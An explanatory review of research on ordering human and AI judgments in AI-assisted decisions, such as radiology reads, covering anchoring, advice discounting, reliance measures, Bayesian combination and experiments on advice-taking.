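# Ordering human and AI judgment: committing before seeing AI answers

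## The possible orders and how they are compared

In AI-assisted decision-making, a person and an AI system judge the same case and the person gives the final answer. Radiologists read scans alongside software that marks suspicious spots, judges receive scores that estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, and physicians consult language models that propose diagnoses. Someone has to decide whether the AI's answer appears before the person starts, together with the case, or after the person has committed to a judgment. Changing the order can be as simple as hiding a panel until the user clicks a button, but the effect on the judgment could be larger. Showing the AI's answer early raises the risk of *anchoring*, because a value that people see early tends to pull their later judgment further than its worth as evidence justifies. The risk with a late display is *advice discounting*, since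 people who already have their own answer tend to give advice too little weight.

### One X-ray in different orders

Suppose a chest X-ray shows a faint shadow in the left lung. A radiologist has to judge how likely it is to be a nodule, a small round growth that can be an early cancer. An AI system has processed the same image and estimated the likelihood of a nodule at 70%.

In *human-first order*, the radiologist first examines the image alone and records a *provisional judgment*, say 30% and "no nodule". The radiologist then sees the AI's 70% and may keep or revise the answer. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, used this order with veterinary radiologists reading X-rays of dogs. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, also use it, calling it a "judge-advisor system" with three stages: first prediction, advice and final decision.

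In *concurrent display*, the radiologist sees the image and the AI's 70% together, before recording anything. The file contains only one human answer, so nobody knows what the radiologist would have said alone. Fogliato and colleagues used this arrangement for their other group of readers, with a red triangle beside every finding that the software rated at 60% or more.

*AI-first order* requires the radiologist to read the AI's output, such as "probable nodule, left lung, 70%", before starting to examine the image. It differs from concurrent display less than the definitions suggest, because a radiologist who has both on the screen can choose to read the AI's output first, and the radiologist's recorded answer will not show this.

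In radiology, human-first order takes the form of *second-reader mode*, in which a radiologist finishes reading an image unaided and then reviews the software's marks. The name is misleading because no second person is involved. Each mark points to a place in the image, and the radiologist has to decide whether it shows something overlooked or is a false alarm. The US FDA's guidance for makers of such software, *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), lists the choice between "concurrent or second read" among the factors that may affect clinical performance.

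In *independent double reading*, two readers, one of which may be an AI, assess the case without seeing each other's results. The radiologist's "no nodule" and the AI's 70% both go on file, and because they differ, the case goes to *arbitration*, where another reader or a panel settles it. The radiologist never gets to revise the first reading, so the AI's answer cannot influence it. The AI must not see the human's answer either, but a physician using a language model can easily reveal it by pasting their own diagnosis into the prompt along with the case.

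In *pre-screening*, the AI acts before any person looks at the X-ray. It might remove the X-ray from the worklist as clear, route it to one reader instead of two, or move it to the top of the queue. The radiologist may never see the figure of 70%, although a place at the top of the queue hints at the AI's assessment. If the AI removes an X-ray, there is no human judgment to combine with the AI's. The FDA puts triage and notification software in a separate device class, outside its guidance on detection software.

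### What papers mean by "AI-first"

The literature's terms for these orders are inconsistent, "AI-first" most of all. *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) defines an AI-first workflow as one that provides the recommendation first and then lets people decide whether to accept it. It applies the label to the concurrent group of Fogliato and colleagues, although those radiologists saw the image and the AI's estimates at the same time. Many studies in human-computer interaction follow this usage. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) does not, and uses "AI as first opinion" for clinicians who see the AI's output before offering any analysis. The trial's preprint, *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), reports that these physicians began by entering the full case into the AI and could use it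 from the outset.

The term "human-first" is also used loosely. Le and colleagues apply it to four "cognitive forcing" designs, interfaces meant to make people think before relying on a machine. Users see the recommendation only on request in the first design, wait 30 seconds for it in the second, and get an explanation without a recommendation in the third. In the fourth, they decide, see the AI's prediction and may then update their decision. Only the fourth records a provisional judgment, so only it meets Le and colleagues' own definition.

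From here on, AI-first order means that the person reads the AI's answer before starting their own analysis, whatever label the original paper used. Concurrent display means any simultaneous display. Human-first order means that the person records a provisional judgment before seeing the AI's answer, and it includes what various authors call two-step, sequential, second-opinion or second-read workflows.

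### What researchers measure

A made-up example shows how the common measures work. A radiologist judges 100 X-rays in human-first order, marking each "nodule" or "no nodule". The AI is right on 80 of them. The radiologist's provisional judgments differ from the AI's answers on 30 X-rays, of which the AI is right on 18 and the radiologist on 12. After seeing the AI's answers, the radiologist switches on 12 of the 18 X-rays where the AI is right and on 3 of the 12 where it is wrong, and changes nothing else. The radiologist's accuracy rises from 74% to 83%.

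| Measure | Definition | In the example | Available under concurrent display? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI | Share of final answers that match the AI's | 85 of 100 | Yes |
| Revision rate | Share of provisional judgments that the person changes after the AI's output appears | 15 of 100 | No |
| Over-reliance | Share of wrong AI answers that the person accepts | 11 of 20 | Yes |
| Under-reliance | Share of right AI answers that the person rejects | 6 of 80 | Yes |

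Agreement is the weakest of these measures, since it rises whether people follow good advice or bad. Over-reliance seems more informative, but it can include errors the AI didn't cause. In the example, the radiologist's final answer matched the AI's wrong answer in 11 cases, but the radiologist had already given that answer unprompted in 8 of them, so only 3 errors came from the AI's influence. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments and finds several ways of calculating over-reliance, which give different results for the same radiologist. The traditional count divides by all wrong AI answers and gives 11 of 20, or 55%. A stricter one considers only cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong, which gives 3 of 12, or 25%. The formula in the paper's appendix divides by all initial disagreements, which gives 3 of 30, or 10%.

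The stricter counts require a provisional judgment, which concurrent display does not produce. Comparisons between orders can therefore only use measures available in every order: final accuracy, agreement, the broad count of over- and under-reliance, and time. Below, "over-reliance" has the broad sense unless stated otherwise. The need for a provisional judgment also helps explain why 20 of the 22 experiments used human-first order at least in part. Most used it to measure reliance, so they provide little evidence about whether a different order would have worked better.

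Revision rates have the same denominator problem. Raees and Papangelis divide switches by initial disagreements, which gives 15 of 30 in the example. Tsuchiya and Baba's phrase "the proportion of cases" could just as well mean 15 of 100.

Where the answer is a number, researchers can measure how far a person moved as well as whether they moved. The *weight of advice* is

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

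The radiologist who started at 30%, saw the AI's 70% and ended at 40% moved 10 of the 40 points toward the AI's estimate, so the weight of advice is 10/40 = 0.25. A value of 0 means no movement and 1 means full adoption. The value is above 1 when someone overshoots the advice, below 0 when they move away from it, and undefined when their first estimate equals the advice. Raees and Papangelis print the fraction upside down in their appendix, which would turn 0.25 into 4. A low weight is a mistake only if the advice was good enough to justify a larger move.

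Medical studies mostly report *sensitivity*, the share of true cases that the reader flags, and *specificity*, the share of non-cases that the reader correctly passes. Screening programmes add the *recall rate*, the share of screened people they call back for further tests. If 10 people in 1,000 have cancer, and a reader flags 8 of them along with 40 healthy people, sensitivity is 80%, specificity is 96% (950 of 990), and the recall rate is 4.8% (48 of 1,000). Plain accuracy would be close to useless here, because a reader who passed everybody would score 99%. The dog X-rays had a milder version of this problem. Only 91 of the 1,320 possible findings were present, so a radiologist who marked nothing would have been right 93% of the time.

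Measuring accuracy also requires a standard for the correct answer. Fogliato and colleagues had labels from 10 to 13 radiologists per image and counted a finding as present when at least half had marked it. A reader who disagrees with the resulting label is counted as wrong even if the label is mistaken.

### Three ways to compare orders

The most direct design assigns each order to a *separate group*. Fogliato and colleagues assigned each radiologist to one workflow, and both groups read the same 40 images, shuffled afresh for every reader. Nobody sees a case twice, so memory cannot interfere. But people differ, and with 19 readers in all, one unusually sharp or unusually trusting radiologist can shift a group's average. Of the 24 radiologists first selected, half had already labelled images for the company's machine-learning effort and half had never worked with AI tools. Such differences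 can be split unevenly between the groups by chance. Adding images helps little; the design needs more radiologists, who are expensive.

A second design has the same people read the same cases under both orders, with a gap between sessions long enough for them to forget the cases. Each reader serves as their own comparison, so the study needs fewer readers. Some cases are memorable, though, and a longer gap gives readers more time to change for other reasons. Researchers can start half of the panel with each order, which balances the effects of general practice but not carry-over that is stronger from one order than the other. For example, a radiologist who learned from the AI's marks in the first session what a faint nodule looks like takes that knowledge into an unaided second session, while a colleague who began unaided has no comparable knowledge to carry over.

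The easiest option is to compare *the same people before and after the AI appears*, within one sitting. Everett and colleagues did this for part of their analysis, using the answers physicians gave before consulting the AI as the baseline. The comparison shows how far each person moved on each case. It does not compare two orders, because we cannot tell from the data what the same physician would have written with the AI's answer in view from the start. Unless a control group takes a second look without AI, we also cannot separate the AI's contribution from the benefit of looking twice. The provisional judgment may also be a poor measure of unaided skill, because someone who knows that help is coming may look less carefully, or more carefully to avoid an embarrassing omission.

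Researchers can run any of these designs in a laboratory or a working clinic. According to the FDA guidance, a laboratory can hardly duplicate clinical conditions, but a field test may be impractical when a disease is so rare that the study would need too many patients. Laboratory cases can also be harder than everyday ones. Fogliato and colleagues favoured images on which earlier radiologists had agreed least, to make any anchoring easier to detect.

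### What repeated exposure does to the comparison

People change as they use an AI system, but Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials of algorithm assistance dealt with this. They define four effects, which can be illustrated with invented numbers for a reader's 200th X-ray. A reader who has never had the AI is right 74% of the time, and one who gets it for the first time on this X-ray is right 83% of the time. Accuracy is 79% for a reader who has had it on all 200 X-rays, and 70% for one who had it on the first 199 and then lost it.

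The *immediate effect* of assistance is 83 − 74 = +9 points. The *habituation effect*, the change in assisted judgment after long use, is 79 − 83 = −4. Their sum is the *global effect* of +5, which is what a hospital would gain by switching the AI on for everyone. The *skilling effect*, the change in unaided judgment after long exposure, is 70 − 74 = −4, so the reader has become worse at working alone. This effect can also be positive, if the AI has taught the reader something. The sign of an effect does not identify its cause. For example, a negative habituation effect could come from growing over-reliance or from under-reliance, if the reader is so tired of alerts that they ignore the good ones.

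These effects distort each design differently. Comparing separate groups, with the AI always on or always off, recovers the +5 but doesn't show the larger early gain or the later loss. Some trials instead decide at random, case by case, whether a reader gets the AI. The same reader then gives "unaided" answers after being changed by the AI and aided answers while only partly used to it, so the estimate can differ from the effect of full deployment. Before-and-after comparisons can also be distorted. If a reader's provisional judgment after long use of the AI resembles that of a reader who has just lost it, the comparison would be 79 against 70, a gain of nine points, when the hospital gains only five.

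Wang and Baiocchi propose a "stepped double wedge" trial to separate the effects. Some people always have the AI, some never do, some start using it at staggered times, and others stop at staggered times. This design needs more participants and gives noisier estimates than a trial that randomises case by case. They developed it to compare assisted with unaided work, but the same concern applies to comparing orders, since a month of committing to an answer before seeing the AI's may train different habits from a month of seeing the AI's answer from the start. Their mathematical analysis assumes that the algorithm stays fixed during the trial and gives a single recommendation. Many language models meet neither condition, although Wang and Baiocchi expect people's behaviour to follow the same dynamics with them.

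## Theory: when order should change the combined decision

Order makes no difference for an ideal reasoner. Suppose that 10% of X-rays like the one described earlier show a nodule. The radiologist's unaided look raises the probability from 10% to 30%, and the AI's analysis alone would raise it from 10% to 70%. The radiologist's evidence therefore multiplies the starting odds of 1:9 by about 3.9, and the AI's evidence multiplies them by 21. If the two are independent, meaning that for any given true state of the lung, knowing one result wouldn't help predict the other, the final odds are 9:1, or 90%. This is higher than either 30% or 70% because both pieces of evidence raise the probability from 10%. The radiologist reaches 90% in either order, passing through 30% if she looks first and 70% if she reads the AI's output first. *Commutativity of probabilistic belief revision* (2025) proves the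 general version for Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising probabilities given evidence.

People rarely multiply odds. Splitting the difference is easier, but it can make order matter. Someone at 40% who splits the difference with a source at 80%, and then with one at 20%, moves to 60% and ends at 40%. In the reverse order, they move to 30% and end at 55%, because the last source always gets half the weight. *Jeffrey Pooling* (Pettigrew and Weisberg, 2025) considers rules for merging the opinions of equally competent sources and shows that, among those that meet a few mild conditions, only multiplying the odds guarantees that order never matters. Multiplying the odds combines 40% and 80% into 73%, rather than the 60% that comes from splitting the difference.

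They also describe a case where order should matter, in which a pundit gives a serious opinion when asked first but is so insulted at being asked second that he adopts wild views. The ideal result holds only if the evidence is the same in either order. Order may also affect a radiologist's evidence, to a lesser degree, because after reading "probable nodule, left lung" the radiologist may not examine the image as they would have examined it alone.

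If order changes the combined decision, the person gives the AI's answer too much weight (anchoring) or too little (advice discounting), or does less work, or the process loses information that an independent judgment would have supplied. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) expresses the weights as exponents in the Bayesian formula, one on the AI's recommendation and one on the person's prior belief. Both equal 1 for an ideal reasoner. "Automation bias" means the AI's exponent is larger than the prior's, and "automation neglect" means it is smaller. A radiologist whose own estimate is 30% and who gives the AI an exponent of 0.5 ends at 66% instead of 90%. The model in *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020) also represents anchoring on an AI as an exponent above 1. Either model predicts an order effect only if order changes the exponents.

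### How much a second judgment adds

The value of independence is easiest to see with numerical estimates. Suppose a person and an AI both estimate some quantity, neither is biased, their errors have standard deviations s1 and s2, and r is the correlation between the errors. The variance of their average is

(s1² + s2² + 2r·s1·s2) / 4.

If both standard deviations are 10, the average has a standard deviation of 7.1 when the errors are independent, 8.1 when their correlation is 0.3 and 9.5 when it is 0.8, so at 0.8 the second judgment adds little precision. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, equate a set of dependent sources with a smaller number of independent ones. By the formula above, two estimates with a correlation of 0.8 are equivalent to 1.1 independent estimates, and even an unlimited number with that correlation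 would be equivalent to only 1.25.

Some of this correlation exists whatever the order, because the radiologist and the AI examine the same blurry image and the AI may have learned from labels from similar radiologists. But if the radiologist reads the AI's answer before forming a view, the AI's error on that case can become the radiologist's error too, which adds to the correlation.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models what happens when people don't account for evidence they share with an AI. It defines overlap as the fraction of the AI's information that is redundant given what the person knows, and assumes that people treat the AI's answer as fully independent. In the X-ray example, suppose the radiologist has already considered everything the AI detected. The radiologist's estimate should then stay at 30%, but it rises to 90%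 if they treat the AI's result as new evidence.

When overlap is low, people in this model benefit even from a weak AI. At intermediate overlap, a weak AI makes their decisions worse and is better withheld until it improves. When overlap is high, assistance is never the best option, and the person should decide without the AI until it is good enough to decide alone. Amin and colleagues also find that, at every level of overlap, a sufficiently capable AI working alone beats the assisted person. This result depends on their assumption that people never get better at using AI.

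Correlation neglect can lead a person to double-count evidence in either order, but the mistake is easier to correct when the human judges first. A hospital that records its radiologists' provisional judgments can check how large their errors are and how often they coincide with the AI's. It needs both figures to choose the right weights for the two judgments.

### Counting the AI twice

Suppose a person and an AI make independent errors of 10 each. A person who sees the AI's estimate and moves halfway towards it reaches the best possible average, which has an error of 7.1. Suppose a later step, such as a hospital's scoring formula, then averages that answer with the AI's estimate again. The result gives the AI three-quarters of the weight, and the error rises to 7.9. The person's adjustment was sound, but the formula counted the AI's estimate a second time. If the formula had used the person's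 provisional judgment, made before seeing the AI's estimate, the error would have been 7.1.

A later step of this kind can make order matter even when order doesn't affect the accuracy of the person's own answer. Suppose a person who commits first gives the AI's answer a weight of 0.3, and a person who starts from the AI's answer gives it 0.7. Both weights are equally far from the ideal of 0.5, so both people end with an error of 7.6. If the hospital then averages each person's answer with the AI's, the error falls to 7.4 for the person who committed first and rises to 8.6 for the person who started from the AI's answer. Anchoring therefore does the most harm when a later step treats the human answer as independent of the AI's.

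The effect grows when many people consult the same system. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) describes AI-assisted forecasting as a new form of social influence, in which many individuals privately consult one authoritative source. Suppose ten forecasters have independent errors of 10. The average of their unaided forecasts has an error of 3.2. If each of them first moves halfway towards the same AI, whose error is also 10, every individual improves from 10 to 7.1, but the error of the group's average rises to 5.2. The ten forecasters' own errors mostly cancel out, and the AI's error, which they now share, doesn't. An organiser who had the ten provisional forecasts could count the AI as an eleventh forecaster and get 3.0. (Rules for merging recorded judgments have more options than equal weights.)

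### Giving a better AI too little weight

The opposite failure matters more when the AI is clearly better than the person. Keep the human error at 10 and reduce the AI's to 5, still independent. Bednarik and Schultze (2015), in *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*, derive the best weight on advice from the two error variances:

best weight on the AI = s1² / (s1² + s2²) = 100 / 125 = 0.8,

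where s1 is the human's error and s2 the AI's. This weight brings the combined error down to 4.5. A person who has committed to an answer and gives the AI only 0.3 ends at 7.2. That is better than working alone, but much worse than the AI's 5. Even meeting the AI halfway gives 5.6. In this example the person improves on the AI only by giving it a weight above 0.6.

People could give the AI such low weights because they overrate themselves, and Bednarik and Schultze add this to their model. A weight of 0.3 would be right for someone whose typical error was about two-thirds of the AI's. Here the person's typical error is twice the AI's, so the misjudgment would have to be large. Milder overconfidence does less harm. If the person underestimates the ratio of their error variance to the AI's by a factor of three, the weight falls to 0.57 and the error is 5.2, only slightly worse than the AI alone.

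All of this assumes that the human's and the AI's errors are independent. If their correlation is 0.5, the best weight on the AI in this example is 1, so the human estimate adds nothing and the person does best by adopting the AI's answer. To judge whether a weight of advice is too low, we therefore need to know this correlation as well as both accuracies.

For yes-or-no judgments there is no halfway, and the person can only keep their answer or switch. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) models this as a problem of telling right advice from wrong. If the person is right with probability pH and the AI with probability pAI, the accuracy of the final decision is

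pH·pAI + pH·(1 − pAI)·(1 − FAR) + (1 − pH)·pAI·HR.

The hit rate, HR, is how often the person takes the AI's advice when only the AI is right, and the false alarm rate, FAR, is how often the person takes it when only the person is right. In the earlier made-up example, the radiologist was right on 74% of X-rays and the AI on 80%, with a hit rate of 12 in 18 and a false alarm rate of 3 in 12. The formula gives a combined accuracy of 84%. The true figure was 83%, because the formula assumes independent errors and in the example both were wrong on the same X-ray more often than they would be by chance.

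Suppose that showing the AI's answer earlier makes the radiologist more willing to accept it, whether it is right or wrong, and raises both acceptance rates by 10 percentage points. Accuracy improves by about 0.6 points, because the AI is more accurate than the radiologist. If the AI were right only 65% of the time, the same change would lower accuracy by about 0.9 points. An order that helps people distinguish good advice from bad would be useful in both cases, but we can't tell from the formula which order does that.

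### Looking less after the AI has answered

So far the quality of the human judgment has been treated as fixed. In practice, people choose how much effort to put into a judgment, and seeing the AI's answer first can change that choice. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (Chen, Lin and Huang, 2026) models a fully rational person who receives advice and then decides how much information to gather, when gathering it takes effort. Even without any biases, this person can make worse decisions with the advice than without it.

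In their example, a patient has one of three conditions. Treatment scores 3 points in the severe condition (10% of patients), 1 point in the mild one (30%), and −3 points in the third (60%), where it is harmful. Withholding treatment always scores 0. Without AI, the doctor does better by running tests before deciding, and averages 0.364 points.

Now an AI flags every severe case and no others. The doctor treats the flagged patients, which contributes 0.3 points on average. Treatment would slightly help one in three of the remaining patients and harm the other two, so testing to tell them apart is no longer worth the doctor's effort. The doctor stops testing and treats none of them. The average result falls to 0.300, a loss of 17.6%, although the AI made no mistakes. The doctor is still better off, because the tests had required effort worth 0.244 points. But some patients with the mild condition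 miss treatment they would have received after testing.

Chen and colleagues prove that when there are only two possible states, advice never lowers the average quality of a rational person's decision, for any payoffs and a broad class of effort costs. Deciding only whether a chest X-ray shows a nodule would be safe by this result, but a radiologist is usually looking for other things as well. A somewhat better AI may not help. Wherever a harmful signal exists, they can construct a series of increasingly informative signals along which decisions first get worse and only later improve.

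Human-first order would help the doctor in the example, because the tests would be complete before the flag appeared. It would also bring back the cost of testing, and someone has to decide whether the better treatment is worth that cost. The protection also depends on how careful the doctor's first look is, and a doctor who knows that help is coming may just make a quick guess. For tasks where people and AI search for solutions, *When Should AI Follow?* (2025) still describes it as an open question whether the AI should search first, second or in parallel.

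### What the psychological accounts predict

The classic account of anchoring comes from Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). They spun a wheel of fortune in front of people, asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number it landed on, and then asked for an estimate. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw a 10 and 45% among people who saw a 65. Tversky and Kahneman attributed this to *insufficient adjustment*, in which people start from the number in front of them, move in the right direction and stop too early.

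The number on the wheel carried no information, so any movement towards it was a mistake. An AI's estimate usually carries some information, so movement towards it is not enough to show anchoring. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists' final estimates gave a weight of 0.57 to their own baseline and 0.41 to the AI, which the paper interprets as anchoring. If the pathologists and the AI had been equally accurate, with independent errors, 0.41 would have been slightly too little weight on the AI.

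If people adjust too little from the first answer they consider, they can over-rely on the AI when its answer comes first and discount its advice when their own comes first. Suppose they always move 60% of the distance they should towards the other answer. With a human error of 10 and an AI error of 5, a person who starts from their own answer ends with an error of 5.7, and one who starts from the AI's ends with 4.6. If the human error is 5 and the AI error is 10, the two results swap. On this account alone, it is best to start from the answer of whoever is more accurate. But the calculation assumes that people examine the case equally well after seeing the AI's answer, and the doctor who stopped testing examined it less well.

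Another model of adjustment makes the opposite prediction. *Information Order Effects on Expert Judgment* describes Hogarth and Einhorn's belief-adjustment model, in which people update after each item of evidence, and contrary evidence lowers a belief more when that belief is higher. Suppose a favourable item moves someone halfway to 100% and an unfavourable one moves them halfway to 0%. Starting from 50%, seeing the favourable item first moves them to 75% and then 37.5%, while the reverse order moves them to 25% and then 62.5%. The later item has more influence in both cases, a pattern known as recency. *Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process* (1990) explains that the model predicts no order effect when all the evidence supports the same conclusion. Experiments in *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) found recency with conflicting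 items, and more of it when the items were further apart.

In human-first order, this model implies that the AI's answer should get extra weight when the person and the AI disagree, because it arrives last, which is the opposite of advice discounting. The difference may be that the belief-adjustment model is about outside evidence, whereas in human-first order the earlier item is the person's own conclusion.

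People may defend such a conclusion through *selective search*. Jonas, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues found that people preferred supporting information more strongly when it came piece by piece than when it came all at once, and they attributed this to heightened commitment. Human-first order presents the AI's answer as a separate later piece, so it could encourage people to look for reasons why the AI is wrong. But AI-first order can also bias how people treat later information. *Information distortion in the evaluation of a single option* (Bond, Carlson and colleagues, 2006) tested the idea that people bend later information to fit an initial disposition, and an AI answer of "probable nodule, left lung" could create that disposition as easily as the reader's own glance. Unlike insufficient adjustment, selective search also predicts that the reader may leave parts of the image unexamined and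 miss something in the right lung.

Agreement can strengthen the effect. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) analysed a trivia tournament in which each team had two AI systems. Under-reliance rose to 64.5% when one of the systems repeated the team's own wrong answer. Some of that may have been reasonable, since the team saw two votes for its answer and one against.

The most direct argument against asking for a provisional judgment is people's *reluctance to reverse a stated view*. Falk and Zimmermann (2018), in *Information Processing and Commitment*, found that asking people to write down an initial estimate before receiving more information substantially reduced the accuracy of their final beliefs. They attribute this to an internal desire to be consistent. Their earlier experiments (Falk and Zimmermann, 2011) found that other people value consistency too, and that people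 anticipate this, which suggests that a provisional judgment will be harder to abandon if colleagues can see it. Soll and Mannes (2011), in *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved*, report a related asymmetry in which people often ignored advice when revising their own estimate but averaged when combining two estimates from others.

If this account is right, the harm comes from recording an answer rather than from thinking first. A radiologist could study the image alone, then see the AI's output before writing anything down. This would keep the independent look and reduce the commitment, but the hospital would lose the record of the radiologist's initial judgment, which it needs to measure reliance and to merge the two judgments later.

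*Conflict detection* is the main psychological argument for human-first order. *Thinking Twice* (Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske, 2026) bases its prediction on the three-stage model that Pennycook and colleagues published in 2015. In this model, a problem first triggers several quick intuitions. The person then monitors them for conflict and, if they notice none, accepts the strongest intuition with little scrutiny. If they notice a conflict, they begin to deliberate more slowly. They can then set the first answer aside and consider alternatives ("cognitive decoupling"), or use the extra thought to justify the answer they already had (rationalisation).

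In one well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people first think that the ball costs 10 cents. If they have written that down and the AI answers 5 cents, the disagreement is hard to overlook. Someone who reads "5 cents" first has no answer of their own to compare it with, and can accept it without working anything out. Hussein Keke and colleagues therefore expect better decisions in human-first order than under concurrent display. They found this in their experiment with such puzzles, but the AI's answers were always correct, so people could also have improved by copying them.

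That prediction does not always follow from the model. Someone who has committed to a wrong answer may notice the conflict, rationalise it away and become more confident. And if the radiologist and the AI both miss the same faint nodule, there is no disagreement to prompt the radiologist to look again.

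## Experiments on advice between people

Before AI systems gave much advice, psychologists studied the same questions with human advisers. Most of their experiments use the *judge-advisor* design, in which a participant (the "judge") makes an estimate, sees someone else's estimate, and then gives a final one.

Most experiments on advice between people use the human-first order, with a person in place of the AI. Participants make an estimate before they see the advice. Researchers need this first estimate to calculate the weight of advice, which measures how far people move away from it. The many studies of how much people listen to advice therefore cover only this order, and only a handful of experiments test others.

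Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants, all from this design. Judges moved 37% of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested neither good nor bad advice, 48% when it suggested good advice, and 32% when it suggested poor advice. The best weight for an equally accurate, independent adviser is 50%, so 37% is too low for a typical peer. Even 48% is too low if the adviser is actually better than the judge, and 32% could be too high for a very bad adviser.

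*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) tested whether people treat identical advice differently when told it comes from an algorithm. In the first experiment, 202 participants guessed a person's weight from a photograph, saw the advice "163 pounds" and guessed again. The true weight was 164. Some participants read that the advice came from other people, and others that it came from an algorithm. Both descriptions were true, because the "algorithm" averaged 415 earlier guesses. The weight of advice, meaning the fraction of the way participants moved toward it, was 0.30 for people and 0.45 for the algorithm. Someone who first guessed 184 pounds would therefore end at about 178 or 175, still more than 10 pounds too high. The preference for the algorithm weakened when participants had to choose between its estimate and their own. A simple average also differs greatly from a current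 language model, which can argue for its answer.

### Advice that arrives before the first answer

In *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making*, Sniezek and Buckley (1995) gave judges general-knowledge questions with two possible answers. Some judges chose an answer before seeing the answers of two advisers, and others saw the advisers' answers first. The judges who saw the advice first were more overconfident. But Koehler and Beauregard (2006) point out in *Illusion of Confirmation from Exposure to Another's Hypothesis* that each judge rated confidence in their own final answer, and those answers could differ in accuracy between the groups.

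Koehler and Beauregard therefore had everyone rate the same estimates. In the first of their three experiments, 40 students acted as advisers and dated 100 historical events, such as the completion of the Empire State Building. Each adviser's dates went to two other students. One had already dated the events alone, and the other saw each event together with the adviser's date (concurrent display). Both then judged how likely the true year was to fall within a given interval around the adviser's date.

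By that point both students had the same information. Yet those who had seen the advice early gave the interval an average probability of 53.1%, compared with 48.1% for those who had answered first. The interval contained the true year only 18.5% of the time, so both groups were far too confident, and seeing the advice early increased the overconfidence. The difference was between three and six percentage points in all three experiments. In the second experiment, some students first rated how much the advice had influenced them. The most common rating was the maximum, but giving a rating did not reduce their confidence in the advice.

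The third experiment, with 88 students, suggests where the extra confidence came from. Students who had already seen the adviser's date tried to give the date they would have chosen without it. Their median answer was 20 years from the adviser's, compared with 55 years for students who had answered first. They took this closeness as support for the advice, although the advice had influenced their "own" date. Koehler and Beauregard call this an "illusion of confirmation". Asking radiologists what they would have said alone, once they have seen the AI's output, is therefore a poor substitute for a provisional judgment.

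Reconstructed answers can also distort the weight of advice, which came out at 0.32 for these students, against 0.38 for those who had answered first. The difference could be chance, but it is in the wrong direction, since the students who saw the advice early ended up closer to it. Their reconstructed starting points had already moved towards the advice. The experiments measured closeness to the adviser and confidence in the advice, so they don't show which order produced more accurate dates. Koehler and Beauregard suggest that the early pull towards the adviser might even improve accuracy, by offsetting people's usual tendency to discount advice.

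### Judging from advice alone

Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012) did measure accuracy in *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions*, and they also prevented some participants from forming their own view. Participants estimated the calories in various foods using guesses drawn at random from earlier participants. The "full-view" group knew what each food was, while the "blindfold" group saw only a letter in place of its name and so had to rely entirely on the guesses. The table gives the average errors in calories.

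| | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 67 | 89 | 92 |
| Order in the full-view group | Human-first | Concurrent display | Concurrent display |
| Error, full view | 76.2 | 76.0 | 78.2 |
| Error, blindfold | 66.0 | 66.1 | 63.9, then 66.2 after learning the food |
| Error of a plain average of the opinions | about 55 | about 54 | about 57 |

People who didn't know what they were judging were more accurate in all three studies, although they were less confident. In Study 1, the full-view group kept their first answer in 52.5% of cases. They had six opinions on each food, including their own, but their final error was about the same as the error from averaging two opinions picked at random (74.1). The blindfold group weighted the opinions more evenly. Neither group did as well as a plain average.

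Radiologists have to see the X-ray they are judging, so the full-view groups are more relevant here. Their error was almost the same whether they recorded an answer first (Study 1) or saw the food and the advice together (Study 2). These were separate experiments with slightly different sets of opinions, so the comparison is loose, but it gives no sign that recording a first answer made people less accurate. Knowing the food seems to have been enough for people to favour the opinions that fitted their own hunch.

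That is evidence against blaming commitment itself, which Falk and Zimmermann found harmful in their experiments. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel prefer a different explanation, that people know the reasons behind their own answer but can't see the reasons behind anyone else's. If they are right, skipping the provisional judgment would not make people more open to advice, but showing them the adviser's reasons might.

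Study 3 came closest to AI-first order. The blindfold group made an estimate from five opinions, then learned what the food was and could revise the estimate. They changed about 80% of their answers, and the two estimates differed by 56 calories on average. The revisions did not improve accuracy, but the group's confidence rose from 44% to 60%. They still did better than the group that had seen the food and the advice together. But they had to record an estimate based on the advice before learning what the food was, a step that AI-first order normally lacks.

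People can also favour their first answer less without giving it up. In another paper, Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012) had some participants take another person's perspective when they combined the opinions. These participants weighted the opinions more equally and were more accurate than those who judged from their own perspective.

### One adviser and a photograph

Order had the opposite effect in the experiments in *Pushing away from representative advice* (Rader, Soll and Larrick, 2015). Participants guessed the age of a person in a photograph, with advice from a single source. The Association for Psychological Science's *Some Advice on Advice* describes one online study with 605 participants. Half received the advice before seeing the photograph, while the others guessed first and could then revise. The researchers presented the advice as one other participant's answer, but it was the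 median guess of a separate group.

In all five studies, people who saw the advice first ended close to it less often than people who had guessed first, contrary to what a simple anchoring account predicts. Suppose the task is to guess someone's age and the advice is 41. A participant who has already guessed 42 is likely to take the advice as confirmation and stay at 42, while one who has only the advice may notice some grey hair and move to 46. In one of the studies, Rader and colleagues found that participants who saw the advice first were more likely to evaluate it unfavourably and to look for additional cues.

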